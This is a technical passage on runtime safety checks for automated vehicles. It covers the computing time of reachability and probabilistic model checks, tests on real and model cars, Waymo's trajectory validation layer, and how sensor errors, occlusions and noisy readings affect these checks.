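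Looking further ahead also takes longer. If a pedestrian has three options at each step, there are 27 possible sequences after three steps and 59,049 after ten, although sequences that lead to the same situation can share states. A reachability check avoids this branching because each box covers all possibilities at once, so the number of boxes grows only in proportion to the time covered. However, the boxes get larger as uncertainty accumulates, so the program may need shorter steps and more passes to avoid rejecting safe commands.

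The time a check has to cover depends on the vehicle's speed. Musau and colleagues chose one second partly because their model car can stop within that time from speeds below 1.5 m/s. A full-size car braking at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s needs 3.75 seconds and 56 m to stop, so the check would need almost four times as many boxes with time steps of the same length.

### Cheaper ways to repeat a check

Consecutive cycles are usually similar, so recalculating everything is wasteful. Parametric model checking does most of the work before the drive by leaving the model's probabilities as symbols and deriving a formula for the result. In the earlier example of a pedestrian who may continue and then fail to slow down, the risk was 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The stored formula would be p × q, and the software would only have to insert the current values in each cycle. Mitsch and Platzer's monitors save time in a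 similar way.

The formula is valid only while the model has the same branches. It can handle a pedestrian who becomes more likely to stop, but not a second pedestrian or a new path for the vehicle. In the parking study, both the positions and the probabilities change in every cycle, so developers would need a separate formula for each arrangement of road users on the grid. The formulas can also become very long in larger models.

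Incremental model checking reuses results from the previous cycle. A model checker usually computes the probability for every state in the model, so if the pedestrian then does something the model included, such as slowing down, the software already has the answer for the new state. It has to calculate again only if the pedestrian does something unexpected, the plan changes, or the old model no longer extends far enough into the future.

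Another approach is to run quick checks first and use slower ones only when needed. The parking agent already does this in a simple form, since it builds no model for a person who is standing still outside the safety zones. A stricter version could use distance alone. In four seconds, a car at 5 mph covers 9 m and a pedestrian walking at up to 2 m/s covers 8 m. Anyone who starts more than 18 m away can't come within 1 m of the car in that time, so the agent doesn't need to run PRISM for them. The quick check must never rule out someone who could become a danger, even if that means passing more people on to PRISM than necessary.

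These methods reduce the average time more than the longest time. The distance check may clear everyone in the car park on a quiet evening, but on a busy afternoon it may clear nobody, and the software then has to run all the slower checks as well. Incremental checking similarly saves the least time when several people do something unexpected at once. None of the times in the table come from parametric or incremental model checking, so their benefit in a real vehicle remains to be measured.

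### Average times and late verdicts

The average check took 9.36 milliseconds, against a deadline of 25. But when the real model car drove at 1 m/s, the slowest check in a one-minute run took 31.6 milliseconds on average, and in some runs it took much longer. A low average can't guarantee that every check meets the deadline, because a few checks can be slow even if most are fast. The slow checks may also come at the worst moments. For instance, with a separate PRISM model for each road user, the check takes longest when the car is surrounded by people.

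The longest observed time is more useful than an average, but it isn't a guaranteed maximum. Even if SENTIL's cycles were independent, its two hours without a missed deadline would be compatible with a true rate of one miss every 40 minutes. Quansah and Bonnah argue that SENTIL does the same work whatever the readings are, and they attribute the small variations to the operating system. This isn't quite true of the stored list of minima, which grows long when the distance to the car ahead has been increasing for a while. If another car then cuts in, the short new distance makes SENTIL delete the whole list in one cycle, although deleting a few hundred numbers takes very little time.

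To guarantee a deadline, engineers need the worst-case execution time, an upper limit derived by analysing the program and the processor. They also need a real-time operating system, which can give urgent tasks priority and a fixed amount of time. Musau and colleagues instead used ordinary Linux and ROS, a widely used framework for connecting robot programs, and they consider their software's timing too complex to analyse exhaustively. They therefore report the longest times they observed and the share of missed deadlines.

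If a check is late, the car must not treat the missing verdict as a pass. Musau and colleagues let the current pass finish if it overruns, because an incomplete set of boxes proves nothing. Since their algorithm is anytime, it could instead stop at the deadline and use the verdict of the last complete pass. That verdict would be just as reliable but more cautious, and the check would be late only if the first pass missed the deadline.

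PRISM, as used in the parking study, has no such intermediate result, so the parking agent slows down or stops instead. A set-based planner similarly falls back on its last verified plan.

If a late verdict rejects the action, the car should normally still respond, since a moment of unnecessary braking is usually less harmful than continuing. The value of a late approval depends on the car's speed. At 5 mph, the car moves 0.22 m in one cycle, less than one square of the parking model's half-metre grid. At 30 m/s, it moves 3 m, or six squares, and the approval applies to a situation that no longer exists. The software can reduce this problem by starting the check from where the car will be when the result is due, instead of where the sensors last measured it.

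Braking after every late check is practical only if late checks are rare. If ProbGuard ran in every cycle on Apollo, about half its checks would be late, and the car would brake too often to make much progress. On the real model car at 1 m/s, only 0.03 per cent of checks exceeded the 25-millisecond limit, or about one every three minutes.

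## Tests on real vehicles and errors in sensing

Only a few of these checks have run on a real vehicle. The longest test was SENTIL's 87 km drive, but the monitor only reported violations. The other trials took place on closed sites, at low speeds and with little or no real traffic.

### Swerving around a virtual obstacle

Althoff and Dolan tested their set-based check at Robot City, a former steelworks in Pittsburgh, on a Cadillac SRX that Carnegie Mellon University had converted for automated driving. On each lap of a closed loop, the car changed lanes and back twice, once over potholes and loose tarmac and once on a better surface. They recorded 14 runs on the bad surface and 13 on the good one, all at 7.5 m/s (17 mph).

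The obstacle and the other vehicles existed only in software, because a failure with real ones could have caused a crash. The drives tested whether the car moves as the software predicts, but only partly. The researchers drew the set of possible starting states around the states recorded in these same runs, so the drives don't show whether a new run would start inside that set. The researchers expect more variation in other places and weather. The car also had to keep a constant speed because they had no access to the inner workings of its cruise control, so no run tested the braking manoeuvre that ends each verified plan.

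The check took 4.2 seconds on a laptop for a manoeuvre lasting 7.5 seconds. The car travels about 31 m during the check, so a new plan can only begin that far ahead. Althoff and Dolan wanted a result within about 0.1 seconds if a child steps into the road, but they could not achieve this in 2014. They planned to verify a few typical evasive manoeuvres beforehand and store the results.

### A truck, an electric car and a pedestrian

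The Tata Ace truck drove in a small car park that the Sheffield researchers had laid out for the tests. Al-Nuaimi reports that it could avoid objects, look for a free space and park. He doesn't say how many runs, collisions or emergency stops there were. Square printed markers, similar to QR codes, showed the truck where the free spaces were. All the PRISM results he reports come from the simulated truck, so the drives are evidence for the sensors and controls but not for the probability check.

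*Online Monitoring for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes tests in which a runtime check controlled a car's brakes near a real person. The tests used a Polaris GEM, a small electric car, in an indoor arena of about 280 m². The software assumes that the pedestrian is heading for one of three known goals and estimates which is most likely from their movements so far. It then predicts a path to that goal, widens it to allow for measurement errors, and brakes if the widened path overlaps the car's reachable set over the next three seconds.

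Du and colleagues describe two test cases on a real car. In one, a pedestrian walked beside the lane and the car drove past without braking. In the other, the software predicted that the pedestrian would cross and signalled the car to brake. They don't report the car's speed or how often they repeated each case. The check took just under 0.1 seconds on average.

That is over forty times faster than the check in Pittsburgh, but the check is also weaker. The car's "reachable set" comes from a limited number of simulated paths, each widened by a margin. In replayed simulations, it contained the car's actual position in 92 to 99 per cent of time steps, whereas a true reachable set would always contain it. For the pedestrian, the software uses one predicted path instead of everything the person could do. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only cases in which this prediction was right.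 They did not test a pedestrian who seems to be walking along the lane and then turns into it, which is the kind of case for which a car needs a check.

### Model cars that crashed less, and one that crashed more

The one-tenth-scale racing cars of Musau and colleagues can hit things without hurting anyone, so the researchers could test many more situations. On the real track, which is about 13 m long and little more than 2 m wide, they measured computing times in 30 one-minute runs per setting, at 0.5 and 1 m/s. The published crash rates come from their simulator, where cars raced at up to 1.5 m/s, with and without obstacles on the track. Each of the twelve settings had five one-minute runs. Converted into numbers of runs, the rates are:

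| Main controller | Runs with a crash, no check | Runs with a crash, with check |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the centre line | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network that steers from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Steers towards the largest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The result for the centre-line controller is impressive because that controller does nothing to avoid collisions. Musau and colleagues write that crashes also fell for the other two controllers, but in their own figures crashes rose for the gap follower. With the check, it crashed ten times, all at 0.5 m/s in the races with fewer opponents, where it had not crashed without the check.

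A check of this kind only decides when the backup controller takes over. Here the backup was a slower gap follower, limited to 0.3 m/s, which stops if anything comes within half a metre. The researchers acknowledge that nobody had proved this backup safe. They later removed the remaining crashes by looking more than one second ahead, but the backup then drove much more of the time. The set-based planners described earlier avoid relying on an unproven backup by verifying the fallback path before the car uses it.

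### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has described a similar check in its commercial cars. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), a separate onboard layer verifies the trajectories that the company's generative driving model produces. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision, the layer is supposed to stop the car from following it.

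Such a layer makes sense because even the best AI models hallucinate and nobody can press "reload" on a moving car, as Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, points out in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). How well the layer works is harder to judge, because Waymo's 2026 post gives no figures for how often it rejects a path, how many bad paths it lets through or how long it takes. The post also doesn't specify what the layer assumes about other road users or whether it has its own sensors.

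The layer is based on AI, and Waymo mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI among its techniques. The limits it enforces may be exact, but a learned program can misjudge whether a path respects them. The layer's approval is therefore not a proof like the one a reachability check provides, unless Waymo has an unpublished proof about the layer.

Outsiders can count crashes and traffic violations, but these depend on the whole car, not just the layer that checks its paths. Cars could build up a good safety record over 200 million miles whether the layer prevented a crash every day or hardly ever intervened. To find out which, outsiders would need a log of rejected paths or a way to replay recorded scenes with the layer switched off. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) treats the 2025 disclosure as an attempt to build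 trust after incidents in which pets died. The disclosure may well build trust, but it doesn't give outsiders a way to test the layer.

A verification layer that works perfectly can still approve the wrong path if a percept or a rule is missing. For example, roadworks might close a lane that the car's map shows as open, with cones 3 m apart across it. A path between two cones hits nothing and breaks no speed limit. To reject it, the software needs a percept such as "lane closed" and a rule against entering a closed lane. If it lacks either, it will approve the path again in every cycle.

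Some of these percepts are hard to obtain in time. Waymo uses vision-language models to interpret, for example, a police officer's hand signals at a collision, but considers such models too slow for real-time control. The car may therefore have to make several decisions before it has interpreted the signals.

### Missed and false road users

The most serious objection to all these checks is that sensor errors can make them wrong. A check can approve a path through a pedestrian who is missing from the list of road users. It can also reject a safe path because the list contains a pedestrian who doesn't exist, perhaps a reflection in a shop window. The car then brakes unnecessarily, which is unpleasant for passengers and risky if another car is close behind.

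Developers can reduce false detections by accepting more missed ones, or the reverse. The Sheffield truck and the Illinois car both use YOLOv3, a neural network that gives each possible object in an image a confidence score. The software discards objects that score below a threshold. A higher threshold removes more reflections, but also more real people who are far away or badly lit. Al-Nuaimi notes that YOLO detects very small objects poorly, and that cameras in general work poorly in rain, fog and darkness.

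Repeating the check helps only if the errors differ from one image to the next. If a detector misses a person in one image out of ten by chance, it will miss them in three images in a row only once in a thousand. But if it misses someone because they are wearing dark clothes at night, it may well miss them in every image until they are close.

A second sensor of a different type is a better remedy. Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar, partly because radar still works in heavy rain, fog and dust. The software then needs a rule for cases where the sensors disagree. If each of two sensors misses 1 per cent of real pedestrians, and each reports a false one in 1 per cent of empty scenes, the choice of rule has a large effect:

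| The software counts a pedestrian if | Real pedestrians missed | Empty scenes with a false pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| either sensor reports one | 0.01% | 2% |
| both sensors report one | 2% | 0.01% |

These figures assume that the two sensors fail independently. If thick fog defeats both, the second sensor adds little.

For a safety check, it also matters which part of the software uses which sensor. McDermid objected that the planner and the safety layer in the 2020 study probably share sensors. On the Sheffield truck, if the cameras miss a pedestrian, the agent has no belief about one, even if the lidar detects the person clearly. The truck's path planner partly compensates by keeping a distance from anything solid that the lidar finds. The person would still count as an obstacle, but the rules for slowing and stopping near pedestrians would not apply.

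### Assuming that someone is hidden

No additional sensor on the car can detect a vehicle behind a building. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* presents a method that assumes one is there. The software finds every place where the edge of the car's view crosses a lane. It ignores places in lanes that can't matter, such as lanes that never meet the car's route and lanes without right of way, and adds a virtual vehicle at each of the others.

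This vehicle's actual state is unknown, so the software uses a range of starting states. The vehicle may be anywhere along the edge, point up to 22.5 degrees to either side, and travel at any speed from zero to 10 per cent above the limit. The software computes the reachable set for the whole range and verifies the car's path against it, as it would for a visible vehicle.

The researchers tested this in three simulated scenes with perfect sensors. In one, the car is joining a main road, but a container hides oncoming traffic until the car is about 2 m from the junction. Without the virtual vehicle, the car approaches at up to 9 m/s (20 mph), detects a real vehicle too late and brakes as hard as it can, but can't avoid a collision unless the other driver reacts in time. With the virtual vehicle, the car slows early and stops to let the real one pass. Even if the road is empty, the car has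 to slow to about 2.4 m/s (5 mph) before its sensors can cover enough of the road for it to continue.

Most careful drivers would slow down there too, so this seems reasonable. The method is more cautious than a human driver in another scene, where a passing vehicle briefly blocks the view of a side road. The car's sensors had already observed part of that road, but the software ignores those observations once the area is hidden. The researchers suggest keeping track of them, which would rule out many of the virtual vehicle's possible positions. They also planned to test the method on a real vehicle.

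The three scenes involve hidden vehicles in lanes, but hidden pedestrians would slow the car much more. A person stepping out at 2 m/s from behind a van parked 1 m to the side of the car's path could be in that path half a second after becoming visible. With a reasoning cycle of 0.1 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², the car can stop by then only if it passes the van at 1.6 m/s (3.6 mph) or less. On a street lined with parked vehicles, it would have to drive at walking pace. Developers who want the car to go faster have to assume that people step out more slowly, or that most vans have nobody behind them.

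### Old readings and error margins

A correct reading can be out of date by the time the software uses it. On the Sheffield truck, the front camera takes ten images a second, but the eight other cameras take six. With a reasoning cycle of 100 milliseconds, some cycles therefore reuse an earlier image, which can be 167 milliseconds old before any processing. In that time, a car at 5 mph moves 0.37 m and a pedestrian walking at 2 m/s moves 0.33 m. If they are approaching each other, the gap is 0.7 m smaller than it was in the image.

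Combining sensor readings taken at different times adds another error. Du and colleagues measure the pedestrian's position relative to the car, then use the car's position to place the pedestrian on the map. The car's position comes from radio beacons and updates only three times a second. At 5 mph, a position that is a third of a second old misplaces the pedestrian by 0.75 m unless the software corrects for the delay. Du and colleagues report that synchronising the parts of their system was difficult and noticeably affected the safety assessment.

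The usual remedy for sensing errors is an error margin. The largest distance error that Du and colleagues observed for pedestrians was 0.5 m. With that margin, a car that must slow down within 6 m has to do so at a measured 6.5 m. They also run their check with several margins, from small to large. A path that is safe with the largest margin is safe with all the others, but if it passes only with a smaller one, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

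A margin's reliability depends on the tests behind it. Du and colleagues estimate a person's distance from their width in the image, assuming that everyone is 0.47 m wide. A child who is 0.35 m wide and 6 m away would therefore appear to be 8 m away. This 2 m error is four times the 0.5 m error they observed, and it is dangerous because the child is closer than the estimate.

Making every margin very large would solve this, but the car would hardly be able to drive. Musau and colleagues measured the effect in a series of more than 6,000 one-minute runs. They allowed the parameters of the car's motion model to be wrong by an increasing percentage, and recorded how often the check let the main controller drive:

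| Possible error in the parameters | Main controller's share, exact position known | Main controller's share, position estimated from sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 77% |
| 20% | 63% | 58% |
| 30% | 45% | 42% |
| 40% | 37% | 18% |
| 45% | 38% | 2% |

Estimating the position lowers the main controller's share by about 3 to 11 percentage points at levels up to 30 per cent, with the largest drop at 15 per cent. At 45 per cent, the two sources of uncertainty together leave the backup controller driving almost all the time, because the predicted area is about 240 times its original size and nearly always overlaps something.

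### Switching at the 6 m line

Small errors can also make the parking vehicle switch back and forth between 5 mph and 2 mph. Suppose that a pedestrian is exactly 6 m away for several cycles, and that the measured distance is alternately 10 cm too short and 10 cm too long:

| Cycle | Measured distance | "Pedestrian within 6 m" | Target speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 m | true | 2 mph |
| 2 | 6.1 m | false | 5 mph |
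| 3 | 5.9 m | true | 2 mph |
| 4 | 6.1 m | false | 5 mph |

The rules are stable within each cycle, but the target speed changes ten times a second. If the car starts at 5 mph and brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s², it loses 0.2 m/s in one cycle and regains it in the next, so it jerks between 4.6 and 5 mph and never gets close to the required 2 mph.

The same noise has a greater effect on speed estimates. If the measured distance to a stationary pedestrian changes from 6.1 m to 5.9 m in a tenth of a second, the pedestrian appears to be approaching at 2 m/s. This matters because one of the plans in Al-Nuaimi's agent slows the truck only if the pedestrian is getting closer, and another rule stops it for anything that enters the outer zone at speed. Averaging several readings smooths the estimate, but the software then takes longer to detect someone who starts running.

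A simple way to stop the switching is to use two distances instead of one. The car slows down at 6 m but speeds up again only when the pedestrian is more than 6.5 m away. With the readings in the table, it slows in the first cycle and stays slow. However, it sometimes drives at 2 mph when 5 mph would be allowed.

The agent could also wait for several matching readings before it switches. Waiting half a second before speeding up is harmless, but during the same wait before slowing down, the car covers another 1.1 m at 5 mph. In the earlier formula for the gap, adding this delay to the 0.1-second cycle increases the space the car needs to stop from 2.2 m to 4.3 m. The delay should therefore apply only to the less cautious action. A limit on collision probability needs similar treatment, since the computed value can hover around the limit just as a distance can hover around 6 m.

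Neither remedy helps if the rules themselves cause the switching. Even with perfect sensors, a car behind a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s (3 mph) would catch up at 5 mph and fall behind at 2 mph. With the two distances of 6 and 6.5 m, it would alternate between about a second at 2 mph and 0.6 seconds at 5 mph for as long as the pedestrian walks ahead. The agent needs a third action, such as matching the pedestrian's speed. To find this fault before the drive, the model checker would need a model in which the car and the pedestrian move from one cycle to the next.
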